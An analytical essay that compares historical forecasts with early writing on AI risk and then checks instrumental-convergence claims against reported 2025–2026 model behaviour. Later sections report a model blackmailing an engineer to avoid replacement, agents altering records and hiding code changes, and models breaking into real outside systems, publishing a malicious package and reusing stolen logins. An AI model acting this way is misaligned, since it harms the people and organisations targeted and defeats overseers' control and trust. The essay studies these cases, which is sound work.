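In October 1859 a storm wrecked the steam clipper *Royal Charter* off Anglesey, killing about 450 people. Robert FitzRoy, who ran the government's small meteorological department, wanted to warn ships of storms by telegraph. By December 1860 he had 13 weather stations in the British Isles connected by telegraph, and data from five more in France, according to Guinness World Records' *The deadly storm that inspired the first weather forecast* (2025).

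The method required very little theory. A storm moving at 30 miles an hour takes nearly seven hours to travel 200 miles, and a telegram covers the distance in minutes. Once an office in London received a report of a gale on one coast, it could warn the ports in the storm's path. Google Arts & Culture's *Foundations of the Met Office* describes the canvas signals FitzRoy designed for harbour masts. A cone pointing up meant a gale from the south, and one pointing down meant strong winds from the north.

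FitzRoy sent his first storm warning on 6 February 1861, for the north-east coast, and *The Independent* calls it a success. He then told *The Times* that his office had foreseen the gale "with as much certainty as an eclipse", though one storm was little evidence for such confidence.

A warning can be useful even when it is far from certain. Suppose that a day in port costs a shipowner £10 and that a gale does an average of £200 of damage to a ship at sea. Staying in port saves money on average whenever the chance of a gale is above 10/200, or 5%. If gales come on 2% of days, the owner should normally sail. But if half of all gale warnings are false alarms, the chance of a gale after a warning is still 50%, so the owner should stay in port after every warning.

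FitzRoy also started general forecasts for the newspapers that summer. The BBC's *The birth of the weather forecast* quotes him insisting that they were the result of "scientific combination and calculation", not prophecies. They were very popular but less successful than the gale warnings. Guinness World Records' *First regular weather forecast* describes them as vague and often of questionable accuracy, since FitzRoy compiled them by hand from patchy data. He used the same stations and the same limited theory for both services, and these were good enough to show that a gale was coming but often not to predict the day's weather in the south.

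After FitzRoy's death in 1865, a committee led by the scientist Francis Galton criticised his work, and the daily forecasts stopped. In December 1866 the Royal Society's scientists also suspended the storm warnings, because the rules behind them were mainly empirical. Complaints from the ports helped bring the warnings back about a year later. The scientists were right about the state of the theory, but the people who lost a day's work after every false alarm still wanted the warnings, which is fairly good evidence that they were useful.

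A sounder theory took much longer to produce forecasts. During the First World War, the mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson tried to calculate the weather from the laws of physics. He divided the air over part of Europe into boxes and used equations for the movement of air, mass and heat to work out how conditions would change over six hours on a day in May 1910. He calculated that the pressure near Munich should have risen by 145 hectopascals, a result he published in 1922 in *Weather Prediction by Numerical Process*. The real pressure had hardly changed, and 145 hectopascals is more than the usual difference between a deep storm and a fine day.

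The meteorologist Peter Lynch later repeated Richardson's calculation and found that the method was largely sound. Small errors in the starting data had set off fast pressure waves that the real atmosphere did not contain. When Lynch smoothed the data to remove these waves, the calculated pressure change was about −1 hectopascal. A reader in 1922 could easily have concluded from the method's only test that it was useless.

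Richardson estimated that 64,000 people would have to calculate together to keep up with the world's weather. In 1950 Jule Charney, Ragnar Fjørtoft and John von Neumann used ENIAC, an early electronic computer, to make several 24-hour forecasts for North America. Charney had simplified the equations to leave out the fast waves, and the team treated the atmosphere as a single layer with 270 grid points. Each forecast took about 24 hours to compute, just keeping pace with the weather. These coarse-grained forecasts got the broad patterns recognisably right, and leaving out detail made them better.

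### What MIRI found when it looked for precedents

In June 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, the executive director of MIRI, asked the researcher Jonah Sinick to help him test a version of the commenter's doubt. They published the resulting emails as *Can we know what to do about AI?* (Muehlhauser and Sinick, 2013). They started from Scott Aaronson's question about how anyone could act on worries about AI while knowing so little. Aaronson's doubt turned out to rest on his belief that AI was several centuries away. He told Muehlhauser that his view of the most pressing tasks would almost certainly change if he gave significant weight to AI arriving within a few decades.

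Muehlhauser wanted to examine the objection that, even if AI arrives this century, it may be very hard to improve a particular distant event through highly targeted action, because the action may have no lasting effect, fail to achieve its aim or backfire. If so, Yudkowsky's mathematical research on Friendly AI would be a poor choice, and people would do better to improve the institutions that will handle future crises of any kind. Sinick looked for historical cases to test the objection.

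One was the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius, who calculated in 1896 how carbon dioxide affects the Earth's temperature. In a simplified form, the relation is

Δ*T* = *S* × log₂(*C*/*C*₀),

where Δ*T* is the eventual warming, *C*/*C*₀ is the ratio of the new concentration to the old one, and *S* is the warming from each doubling. Arrhenius put *S* at 5 to 6°C after a year of calculation by hand, according to the Zinn Education Project. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gave a best estimate of 3°C and a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C. Arrhenius was therefore too high, but he had the right form of equation and the right order of magnitude at a time when other scientists disputed whether more carbon dioxide would warm the planet at all.

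Arrhenius's predictions were much worse where they depended on people. History of Information's *Svante Arrhenius is the First to Predict the Possibility of Man-Made Global Warming* records that he expected significant warming to take about 3,000 years, because he did not foresee how fast people would burn fossil fuels. He also thought that warming would be good for humanity. MIRI's summary of the project, *How effectively can we plan for future decades?* (2013), points out that people who trusted him might have burned more fuel for humanitarian reasons and done harm. An early prediction can therefore be right about the physics and still mislead planners.

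The Rasmussen report's best-known number was doubtful, but its analysis turned out to be useful. In 1975 the engineer Norman Rasmussen and his team estimated the risk of accidents in American nuclear power stations, before any of them had suffered a meltdown. They used fault trees, which break an accident down into the failures that would have to happen together. As an invented example, suppose a reactor springs a small leak once in 100 years and its emergency cooling fails once in every 1,000 times it is needed. That gives one meltdown in 100,000 years. If operators mistakenly turn the cooling off after one leak in 100, they cause a meltdown every 10,000 years. Both figures may be badly wrong, but the tree still shows that operator error is worth examining.

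Rasmussen's team predicted one accident with core damage per 20,000 years of reactor operation. In *The WASH-1400 Reactor Safety Study* (2013), Sinick noted that only about 500 reactor-years had passed when a core partly melted at Three Mile Island in 1979. If the team's rate was right, the chance of an accident by then was about 2.5%. If the true rate was ten times higher, the chance was 22%, or about nine times as large. This comparison is rough, because a reader of Sinick's piece thought the true total was 1,000 to 1,500 reactor-years, and Sinick noted that the team had not studied the type of reactor used at Three Mile Island.

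Sinick concluded that the case had little relevance to AI because the issue was specific to one field, many people were already worried about it, and some of the small predictions in 21 volumes were bound to look good afterwards. But he may have dismissed it too quickly. According to *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), by the historian of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the team had identified small coolant leaks and operator error as important causes of meltdowns, and both contributed to the accident. Two months before the accident, the commission had disowned the report's summary because its reassuring tone hid the uncertainty in the numbers. Afterwards the commission returned to the method, and by 1982 was using it to review licences and set inspection priorities. *WASH-1400* (1981), a later comparison with operating experience, reports a finding that the margins of error were perhaps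 too narrow, but not necessarily by much.

Sinick also changed his mind about *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 book about population and natural resources. He first thought the project had been doomed because its four authors were all about 31 or younger and seemed to have ignored that people can substitute one resource for another. After Muehlhauser asked him to check, Sinick read the book and was impressed to find a long discussion of substitution and a carefully qualified claim that society would probably collapse by 2100 if resource use kept growing exponentially. The book cannot yet count as a success, though, because a conditional prediction about 2100 has not had much chance to fail.

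Other cases count against acting early. In the 1940s, the mathematician Norbert Wiener feared that automation would make low-skilled workers unemployable and cause a crisis far worse than the Great Depression, so he lobbied trade unions to resist automation. Sinick considered this naive because Wiener had overlooked how markets adjust and how much poor people gain from growth. But Sinick also fell short of his own standards here. In the comments on the LessWrong version of *How effectively can we plan for future decades?*, he admitted that one criticism of Wiener came mostly from a general belief about how people behave, and a reader objected that this defeated the purpose of gathering evidence.

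China's one-child policy was a much more forceful response to a forecast. Officials introduced it around 1980 out of concern about resources, but births per woman had already fallen from 5.9 in 1970 to 2.63 in 1980. Sinick could not tell how much of the later fall to 1.63 the policy caused. The bad effects he listed included human rights violations and a shortage of women for men to marry, and he guessed that the policy had done more harm than good.

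MIRI drew no confident conclusion from so few cases. In a comment on Sinick's LessWrong introduction to the project, Carl Shulman had also pointed out that many of the cases were famous because somebody had shown foresight, so the ratio of successes to failures meant almost nothing. Readers there gave some examples of failures, such as the bunkers Albania built at enormous expense for an invasion that never came.

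AI Impacts tried again with a clearer definition in its *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020), which looked for people who had worked on a severe and complex problem decades ahead, with little feedback and little support from other scientists. A researcher spent about half an hour on each of 20 leads, and none of the cases clearly qualified. The researcher used Leo Szilard's efforts to keep the chain reaction secret as the benchmark, scoring them 7.24 out of 10. Sinick had dismissed the same efforts because anyone could see that a huge release of energy would be dangerous, but AI Impacts was more interested in how little feedback Szilard had.

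Even the runner-up, which scored 7.11, looks less prescient on inspection. In 1945 Alexander Fleming warned that careless use of penicillin would breed resistant bacteria. Doctors were already finding resistant staphylococci in hospital patients in the 1940s, although AI Impacts dated the first documented cases to more than 20 years after his warning. Fleming had seen bacteria become resistant in the laboratory, so he was extrapolating from an experiment.

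AI Impacts suggested two explanations for why it lacked cases of people preparing for a threat without feedback. Either people usually find some way to test their work, in which case AI researchers probably will too, or AI is unusual. Cryptography, one of the survey's more promising leads, supports the first explanation. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor proved that a large quantum computer could break much of the encryption in common use. Nobody had such a machine, but cryptographers could still design replacements and invite one another to attack them with ordinary computers. The United States published its first standards for quantum-resistant encryption and signatures in 2024.

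Such attacks can eliminate a bad design before many people depend on it. SIKE, a candidate for a later American standard, had survived nearly five years of public review when the mathematicians Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke it in 2022. Their attack on its smallest version took about an hour on one core of an ordinary processor. SIKE's designers acknowledged that it was insecure, and it never became a standard.

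### Working out what the laws of nature allow

Shor's proof concerned a machine that engineers could not build. The engineer K. Eric Drexler, who popularised the idea of molecular nanotechnology, calls a related kind of work *exploratory engineering*. An exploratory engineer uses only well-tested physical laws to work out what people could make with better tools. The design must leave generous margins for error, but it need not be the best one possible or ever be built. If the calculation is right, it shows that people with those tools could make something at least as capable as the design.

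The Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky did this for space travel in 1903. A rocket that burns fuel until its mass falls from *m*₀ to *m*₁ gains a speed of

Δ*v* = *u* ln(*m*₀/*m*₁),

where *u* is the speed of the exhaust. Reaching orbit takes about 9.4 km/s, including losses to air resistance and gravity. With an exhaust speed of 2 km/s, which is typical of simple solid fuels, the loaded rocket would have to weigh about 110 times as much as the empty one. Liquid hydrogen and oxygen give about 4.4 km/s and reduce the ratio to about 8.5. Tsiolkovsky could therefore recommend liquid fuel more than half a century before the first satellite. The equation could not tell him who would launch it or when.

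Muehlhauser thought that Drexler had been wrong about dates but that the physical analysis in *Nanosystems* (1992) was "remarkably prescient". This praise is generous, since nobody has built the machines in the book, and the chemist Richard Smalley argued that some of them could not work. Muehlhauser also described how one of Drexler's early warnings had backfired. Drexler had mentioned that self-copying machines might consume the living world, and the public alarm made it harder for scientists to get funding for harmless materials research. The scientists then denied him most of the influence he might have had over the American government's nanotechnology programme.

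For AI, the clearest example concerns chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe wrote an essay about the Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine that the showman Johann Maelzel was exhibiting in America. Poe argued that a mind must be controlling the Turk, because a calculating machine goes from its data to the answer by fixed steps, whereas in chess no move necessarily follows from the one before. A human player was indeed hiding inside, but Poe's argument would also rule out every modern chess program.

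In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon explained how a program could choose a chess move by following fixed steps. The program would give each position a score, counting 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, with small adjustments for features such as mobility. It would then look ahead and assume the opponent always chooses the reply that is worst for the program. If one move allows replies that lead to scores of +3 or −9, and another allows +1 or 0, the program should choose the second, because its worst result is 0.

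Shannon also calculated how much computation this would take. With about 30 legal moves in a position, there are roughly 1,000 combinations of a move and a reply, and a billion combinations of three moves by each side. A machine that took a millionth of a second over each combination would need about 17 minutes per move. Looking ahead to the end of the game would mean examining about 10^120 possible games, which no computer could ever do. Shannon thus knew how a machine with unlimited speed could play perfectly, and why a real machine would have to play less than perfectly.

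Deep Blue combined search with a scoring formula, as Shannon had proposed 47 years earlier. Shannon was less successful in predicting which kind of search would work. He expected good programs to examine only a few promising lines of play, but Deep Blue relied heavily on speed and examined about 200 million positions a second.

Yudkowsky contrasts Poe with Shannon to argue that theorists can clear up a basic confusion long before engineers have the hardware. That is true of chess, where the rules define a win. Nobody has defined a good outcome for humanity as exactly, so a theorist of Friendly AI could not start with a precise goal as Shannon did.

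### The case for waiting

In his 2012 review *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Holden Karnofsky, then co-director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in detail that early theory about safe AGI would probably be wasted. The institute was later renamed MIRI. Karnofsky expected that people would have more limited AI tools before AGI arrived, and that these would be powerful enough to transform either the world or the study of how to make AGI safe, making existing theory useless. He compared some of the institute's work to designing Facebook before the internet was in use. He saw a chance of over 90% that its distinction between "Friendly" and "Unfriendly" goals would turn out to be irrelevant, unimportant or nonsensical.

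Even a project with a 10% chance of being relevant is worth funding if its value, when relevant, is more than ten times its cost. Karnofsky also thought the theory could be dangerous. He expected a disaster more than 90% of the time even if 100 of the world's best-qualified people had checked a proof that an AGI was safe, because complex plans usually fail without feedback. If he was right, a theory that encouraged its owners to switch on an all-powerful system without experimenting first would be worse than no theory.

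Ben Goertzel, an AGI researcher and adviser to the same institute, had proposed an alternative on 29 October 2010, a few weeks after the LessWrong exchange. Goertzel (2010), in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, doubted that anyone could turn an everyday notion like "safety" into a precise mathematical goal. He wanted researchers to build early systems, such as artificial toddlers and robot butlers, study their ethics as well as their intelligence, and develop a theory from the results. Humanity would then decide whether to continue, pause, or build an AI to guard against other AIs. He added that delay would also harm people, since advanced AI could help cure diseases.

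The argument becomes stronger if many more people will work on the problem later. Ten researchers who spend ten years on it do 100 person-years of work. If 1,000 researchers join once AGI is visibly near, they can do the same amount in about five weeks, with better tools and real systems to study. This calculation overstates the time saved when each idea depends on the one before it, because researchers can't work on all of those ideas at once.

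In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, argued for waiting. He said that he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. A Martian colony would take generations to become crowded, and its inhabitants would notice in time to respond. Stuart Russell replied that people were already working on the equivalent of moving the human race to Mars, and that nobody had considered what it would breathe, though settlers would need air from the first day. The two comparisons differ on whether the problem appears gradually after the technology arrives or at once, and Goertzel's plan depends on the same point. He thought that the path to an AI that could rapidly improve itself would be "somewhat gradual", which would leave time to learn from the early systems.

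David Collingridge, who studied technology policy, explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) why waiting for evidence can be harmful even when change is gradual. When a technology is new, people can easily change it but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, industries and habits depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

Leaded petrol is a good example. In 1925, soon after it went on sale in the United States, doctors warned a government conference that it might slowly poison the public. They could not yet prove it, and the industry went ahead. By the time the geochemist Clair Patterson gathered strong evidence of widespread lead pollution in the 1960s, refineries and car makers had built their products around the additive. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped only in 2021. AI Impacts gave Patterson a low score for prescience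 because he was responding to existing harm, but by Collingridge's reasoning, acting that late also made his task so hard.

Collingridge thought people usually could not foresee the consequences of technology, so he recommended making decisions easy to reverse and mistakes quick to detect. Karnofsky and Goertzel could agree with much of this. But even this advice requires some early work, because someone has to protect the ability to reverse a decision before the technology spreads. The philosopher Seth Lazar takes a similarly moderate position in *Anticipatory AI Ethics* (2025), which defends trying to anticipate the effects of AI if people are humble about what they can know and stay within a clearly defined technological horizon.

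### What the useful cases have in common

In the successful cases, people started from something that would still be true when the technology or the danger arrived. FitzRoy relied on the fact that storms travel, Tsiolkovsky on the laws of motion, and Shannon on the rules of chess. Their conclusions were mostly conditional. Arrhenius could say roughly what would happen if carbon dioxide doubled, and Rasmussen's team could say which combinations of failures would melt a reactor core. Arrhenius failed when he predicted how fast people would burn fuel and whether the result would be good for them. Wiener made the same kind of forecast about jobs.

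Most of the early workers could also test something in advance. FitzRoy learned within days whether a gale had come, and cryptographers can try to break a new code immediately. Tsiolkovsky had no rocket that could reach space, but he used laws that physicists had been testing for two centuries. The actions that turned out well were also usually easy to abandon. A false storm warning kept ships in port for a day, whereas China could not easily undo the effects of the one-child policy on a generation of families.

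The sample is small, and its successes are famous partly because they succeeded. Even so, it refutes any general rule that early work is useless. It also suggests which statements about AGI deserved attention in 2010. A complete design for a Friendly AI was unpromising because it needed an untested theory of minds and a definition of "good for people" that nobody could supply. A warning that a capable system might pursue a badly specified goal was much more like Rasmussen's list of failures, because engineers could look for that fault in simple programs years before they had an AGI to examine.

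## Early statements about AI compared with the systems that were built

Engineers have now built AI systems general enough to compare with what people wrote about them in advance. Anyone who picks old statements today already knows which of them came true, which can easily bias the comparison, so it is safer to start from a list drawn up earlier. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) assesses five well-known works about AI written between 1955 and 2008. Famous works tend to be bolder than typical ones, but these were selected before today's language models existed, so knowledge of those models could not have influenced the selection.

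Critics of Eliezer Yudkowsky drew attention to two other statements, one about how developers would reach AGI and one about whether it would grasp human values. Because critics chose them, these two are more likely than most to have been wrong, so the number of correct statements among the seven is not a success rate for early writing about AI.

### Dartmouth, Dreyfus and Searle

In 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon proposed that ten people spend two months of the next summer at Dartmouth College studying "artificial intelligence", a term their proposal introduced. They wanted machines to use language, form concepts, solve problems that only people could then solve, and improve themselves. They thought a carefully chosen group could make a significant advance on at least one of these in a summer. Armstrong and colleagues called this prediction very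 wrong, and thought nobody had completed any of the tasks by 2014.

By 2026 machines could use language fluently and do research in mathematics, so the goals were attainable, but the work took about 70 years. The group was less accurate about the method. They supposed that people could describe every feature of intelligence so precisely that a machine could simulate it. Nobody has written such a description of how people understand a sentence. Developers instead trained neural networks on huge amounts of text. The billions of numbers inside a trained network are in a sense a precise description, but no person wrote them and researchers can interpret only parts of them.

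In "Alchemy and AI", a 1965 paper for the RAND Corporation, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus predicted that the optimism of the time about AI would fade, because research kept going from early success to grand claims and then to unexpected difficulty. He also argued that computers would struggle with the ambiguity of ordinary language, which people resolve by using context and unconscious processes. Armstrong and colleagues found that Dreyfus was often right, and for the right reasons. He was wrong to conclude that computers might be near their limit and that nobody could work directly towards building intelligent ones. Digital computers now handle most ambiguous sentences well.

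A sensible reader in 1965 would probably have trusted the Dartmouth group over Dreyfus, and would have been wrong. The group included Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, and Nathaniel Rochester, who designed the IBM 701, a commercial computer. Their proposal broke the problem into parts, while Dreyfus was an outsider who compared the field to alchemy. The group's main mistake, which is easier to see now, was to expect that computers would soon manage things people find easy, such as understanding English. This seemed reasonable because computers already did impressive arithmetic. But the IBM 701 had about nine kilobytes of memory, so anyone who expected such machines to think was assuming that most of what the brain does is unnecessary for thinking.

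John Searle's 1980 argument about the "Chinese room" is harder to score. Searle imagined a person who answers questions in Chinese by following written instructions, without understanding a word. He concluded that a program could behave exactly like a person and still understand nothing. This puts no limit on what a program can do, so Armstrong and colleagues looked for predictions in the intuitions behind it. They found three:

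- Philosophical progress on the nature of understanding may help people to design better AI.
- Programs that manipulate hand-written symbols will not succeed.
- A project that builds AI from brain-like components is more likely to succeed than one that copies the mind's functions in ordinary software.

In 2014 they counted the prediction about symbols as correct, and it still looks right. They also accepted the one about philosophy, which now looks doubtful because language models improved without any agreed account of understanding. They thought it was too early to judge the one about components. Neural networks borrow the idea of connected cells from the brain, but they run as software on digital chips, so by Searle's standards the wrong approach seems to be succeeding. None of this is much evidence about Searle's foresight, because other people worded the predictions 34 years later and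 he might have rejected all three.

### Kurzweil's predictions for 2009

The inventor Ray Kurzweil's predictions were much easier to check. His book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) described the technology he expected in 2009. Armstrong and colleagues divided the description into 172 statements and gave them to nine volunteers in random order. The volunteers counted a statement as true if it had come true by 2011. Of their 531 judgements, 27% were "true", 15% "weakly true", 14% "weakly false" and 32% "false", and the volunteers could not classify the other 11%.

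Kurzweil's success rate was 42%, or 48% without the unclassifiable cases. In investigations that he commissioned himself, he scored 102 out of 108 (94%) and 127 out of 147 (86%). Armstrong and colleagues were impressed by the 42% because many of the statements were quite specific. They trusted his model of continued exponential growth in computing power more than his judgement, since he seemed to learn little from his mistakes.

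We can't tell whether 42% shows skill without knowing how well other people would have done, because the rate also depends on how safe or bold the statements were. If a well-informed engineer in 1999 had given each of the 172 statements a probability, we could compare the two forecasters' scores.

### Drives that nobody programmed

Steve Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) is more relevant to the dispute over Friendly AI. Omohundro imagined a very capable computer whose only goal is to play good chess. It could play more good chess if it improved itself, acquired more resources, and stopped people from switching it off or changing its goal. It would therefore have reasons to do all of this, although nobody had programmed it to. The same reasoning applies to many other goals, a thesis Nick Bostrom later named instrumental convergence.

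A small calculation shows why the thesis is plausible. Suppose an agent can end up in any of ten states, one of which is being switched off, and each state is equally likely to be the one its goal favours. Staying on is then the better choice for 90% of possible goals. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved more general results of this kind in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). But the 90% is a share of possible goals, and training may not make all of them equally likely. The calculation also assumes that the agent always makes the best choice, although trained models make many mistakes.

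Armstrong and colleagues split Omohundro's thesis into a weak claim, that ordinary AI designs could develop the drives he described, and a strong claim, that they very probably would. They thought that the weak claim was nearly certain but that the strong one needed extra assumptions. For example, people have goals, yet many turn down powerful careers or make no effort to reason better. Someone who holds the strong claim has to assume either that AIs will differ from these people or that these people would change if they became superintelligent.

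Omohundro also expected AIs to make their own preferences consistent, because others can exploit an agent with inconsistent preferences. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea might pay a penny for each swap and keep swapping forever. Armstrong and colleagues replied that people have inconsistent preferences but rarely lose much money this way. An AI might also decide that becoming a strict maximiser was too risky, since it could permanently lose any value it forgot to include.

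### What models did in 2025 and 2026

Laboratories now have evidence about these drives. Fortune (2025) described a test by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Claude Opus 4 was given access to a fictional company's emails and learned from them that another system would replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. Testers had told it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions. In most runs, it threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead.

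Anthropic then tested 16 models from several developers in similar scenarios, and many of them resorted to blackmail. The behaviour resembles Omohundro's drive for self-protection, but the testers had designed the scenarios to leave the models few other ways to avoid replacement. A model might also have treated the scenario as a story to complete. However, Opus 4 resorted to blackmail 55% of the time when its written reasoning described the situation as real, and 7% of the time when it described a test. This is evidence against simple play-acting, although a model's written reasoning is not always a reliable guide to why it does something.

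Anthropic later came to a different explanation, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. The company traced the blackmail to internet text that portrays AI as evil and intent on self-preservation, and said that newer models no longer behaved this way. If so, Opus 4 was imitating a character it had read about rather than reasoning that survival would serve its goals, and people who wrote warnings about AI would have helped make those warnings come true. The blackmail would still be dangerous, but it would be poor evidence that AIs trained on other text would do the same.

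Bad behaviour that developers can train away also counts against the strong claim, but Anthropic reported other failures in follow-up tests. Agents altered records, hid a code change, mislabelled a transcript and coached a person standing in for the user. Some pursued aims that conflicted with the user's instructions, such as protecting another model.

In September 2026, Anthropic reviewed four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. Each exercise asked the model to break into a practice computer and find a hidden piece of data. The instructions said there was no internet access, but someone had left a connection open by mistake. Claude Mythos 5 tried to get an email account, which required a phone number, so it looked for cryptocurrency to buy a number. When that failed, it signed up with a free email service and uploaded a malicious package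 to the main public library of Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database.

Nobody had told the model to acquire money or accounts, but it sought them as means to a narrow goal, much as Omohundro's chess computer would. Anthropic found no sign of any goal beyond the assigned task. Its *Risk Report* (February 2026) had likewise listed "no dangerous coherent misaligned goals" among its findings about earlier models. These findings are reassuring about hidden plots, but the chess computer has no goal beyond its task either, so they don't count against instrumental convergence, the thesis that an ordinary goal is enough to make a system seek resources.

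The strong claim is harder to reconcile with the cases in which models held back. An internal research model stopped its attack when it concluded that its target was real, although it usually carried on when researchers reran the same situation. Claude Opus 4.7 was much less likely to continue when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. An agent willing to sacrifice anything for its goal would have ignored such clues. The exercises also called for breaking in and stealing passwords, so doing this to the wrong target is a smaller step than doing it during an unrelated task, such as booking a flight.

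The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a similar exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) records that the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs. An accidental internet connection is therefore not the whole explanation. AISI's *Incident Report* describes sustained action against real people and organisations, which the institute discovered after noticing unusual data transfers.

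Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes milder cases, some of which are better evidence because nobody had asked the models to attack anything. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that Claude Mythos Preview got an error message from a university's public analysis tool, found a flaw in a program on the server, and used it to run its own commands and finish the calculation. In other cases, Mythos 5 used access tokens to get data that normally costs money. Many of the cases began with unclear or impossible tasks.

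Training may explain these cases better than reasoning about goals does. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that Anthropic is fixing or removing training exercises that rewarded models for getting round the limits on their tools. A model trained this way could acquire a habit of pushing past obstacles without working out that access is useful. Researchers could test this by giving it a restriction that is irrelevant to its task. A model that had only learned the habit might try to get round the restriction anyway, while one that reasoned from its goal would leave it alone.

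One of the October cases doesn't fit Omohundro's thesis. Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide while working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. No one could identify a goal that the tip served, and Anthropic thought the model was making up sample content, so the harm seems to have come from carelessness rather than a drive.

The weak claim has therefore held up well, since models have sought access and resources without being asked to. The evidence for self-preservation is weaker because it comes mainly from invented scenarios. The strong claim is about systems more capable than these, and the record so far is mixed.

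### A blueprint or more computing power

Around 2001, Yudkowsky's organisation, the Singularity Institute (later MIRI), said on its website that it intended to build an AGI from a complete blueprint of a mind. It did not believe that general intelligence would appear just from adding enough data or computing power. Its best guess was that its AI would surpass human intelligence between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010.

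The institute never built such an AI. The general-purpose models of 2026 come from companies that spend billions of dollars on data and computing power, which is much closer to the idea that the institute rejected. The word "simply" makes the institute's statement partly defensible, because developers also needed the transformer and new training methods, but none of them began with a blueprint of a mind.

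Armstrong and colleagues distinguished problems solvable by "grind", meaning hard work and resources, from those that need "insight". They thought grind was fairly predictable because the efforts of many engineers average out into a steady trend. As an example of insight, they asked how anyone could predict when someone would prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Companies have since relied largely on grind to build systems that do mathematical research. If such systems can regularly supply insights, forecasters may be able to treat some missing ideas as a matter of computing power.

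In a discussion of MIRI's 2024 communications strategy, one reader listed the small-team project among Yudkowsky's errors, along with dismissing neural networks and playing down computing power. Another replied that ChatGPT counts against a prediction about self-improving superintelligence only if ChatGPT and the superintelligence have similar designs. That is fair as a point about the final system, which nobody has built, but someone who relies on it can't also cite the bad behaviour of present models as evidence for the prediction.

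In 2022, Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, listed some of Yudkowsky's past claims to argue that people gave too much weight to his estimates of the risk from AI. In 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology to arrive by 2010 and to cause human extinction by default. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he argued that a single small project might improve its AI so fast that it left the rest of the world behind. Garfinkel thought the arguments for such a sudden jump had large gaps at the time and did not justify much confidence.

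Yudkowsky had already defended his side of the debate in 2017, after DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero taught itself Go. Within three days of starting from random play, it was stronger than the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. He saw this as evidence that AI could improve even faster than he had argued. AlphaGo Zero played only one board game and ran on a large company's computers, so its progress is weak support for a claim about small projects and the whole world. It did show how fast a system can pass human level once a method works.

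Other readers thought Garfinkel's method was unfair. Some compared the nanotechnology prediction to a bad school essay that nobody should hold against an adult. Garfinkel answered that few young people start an organisation and devote years of work to such a belief. He also admitted that he had chosen the examples that came to mind first, and that he might drop one about the mathematics of rational choice. His critics argued more convincingly that anyone who explores a new subject will make some bad predictions, and that many people have made fewer only because they never predicted anything important.

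Garfinkel replied that being early with an idea doesn't make a person's probabilities reliable, and that it matters whether the risk is 5% or 99%. He and his critics partly had different uses of forecasts in mind. A developer can get a good list of problems to test for from someone who is badly overconfident about how likely those problems are, but a government deciding whether to stop AI development also needs reliable probabilities.

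### Whether AI would grasp what people value

Yudkowsky's critics and defenders disagree even over what he predicted about human values. In his 2007 essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, he imagined a machine that can make any specified outcome happen. Someone whose mother is trapped in a burning building asks the machine to get her far away from the building, and it does so through a gas explosion that throws her body out. The wish left out almost everything the person cared about, and Yudkowsky argued that no short list of extra conditions would fix the wish.

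Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) that language models had made part of this problem much easier. Anyone can describe the explosion to GPT-4, ask whether it is a good rescue, and get a sensible answer. Barnett took this to mean that developers now had something close to a usable description of human values, which people at MIRI had expected to be very hard to get. He did not claim that people at MIRI had expected a superintelligence to be unable to understand people.

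Yudkowsky and others at MIRI answered that getting values into an AI's knowledge is different from getting them into its preferences. They have good evidence that they held this view before language models. Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, published an essay called *The genie knows, but doesn't care* in 2013. Bostrom wrote in *Superintelligence* (2014) that an AI might understand that its programmers had meant something else and still pursue the goal they had written.

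Barnett's case is stronger on how people expected to specify an AI's goal. Bostrom also wrote that a definition of happiness would eventually have to use terms like mathematical operators and the addresses of memory registers. Developers now write instructions in ordinary English, and models usually interpret them as intended. In the discussion of MIRI's strategy, one reader said it was surprising that helpful "genies" had been so easy to make.

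An AI that judges plans well in ordinary cases may still approve bad ones when a powerful search looks for plans it will approve. Suppose a model wrongly approves one bad plan in 10,000. A person who shows it ten plans will probably never notice, but a system that searches through a million bad plans will find about 100 that the model approves. Barnett's evidence is about how well the model judges plans that people bring to it, while MIRI's worry is about the search.

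The Mythos 5 incident provides some evidence that a real system can know an action might do harm without caring about it. When researchers edited the record to make it clearer that the targets were real, the model acknowledged more often that it might do harm, but it went ahead about as often as before. It stopped only when the evidence that they were real was unambiguous. In a simulated version built by Anthropic, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with 30% for two newer models. The size of the gap between knowing and caring depends on training, and neither side of the original argument had been able to measure it.

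### What developers took from the early work

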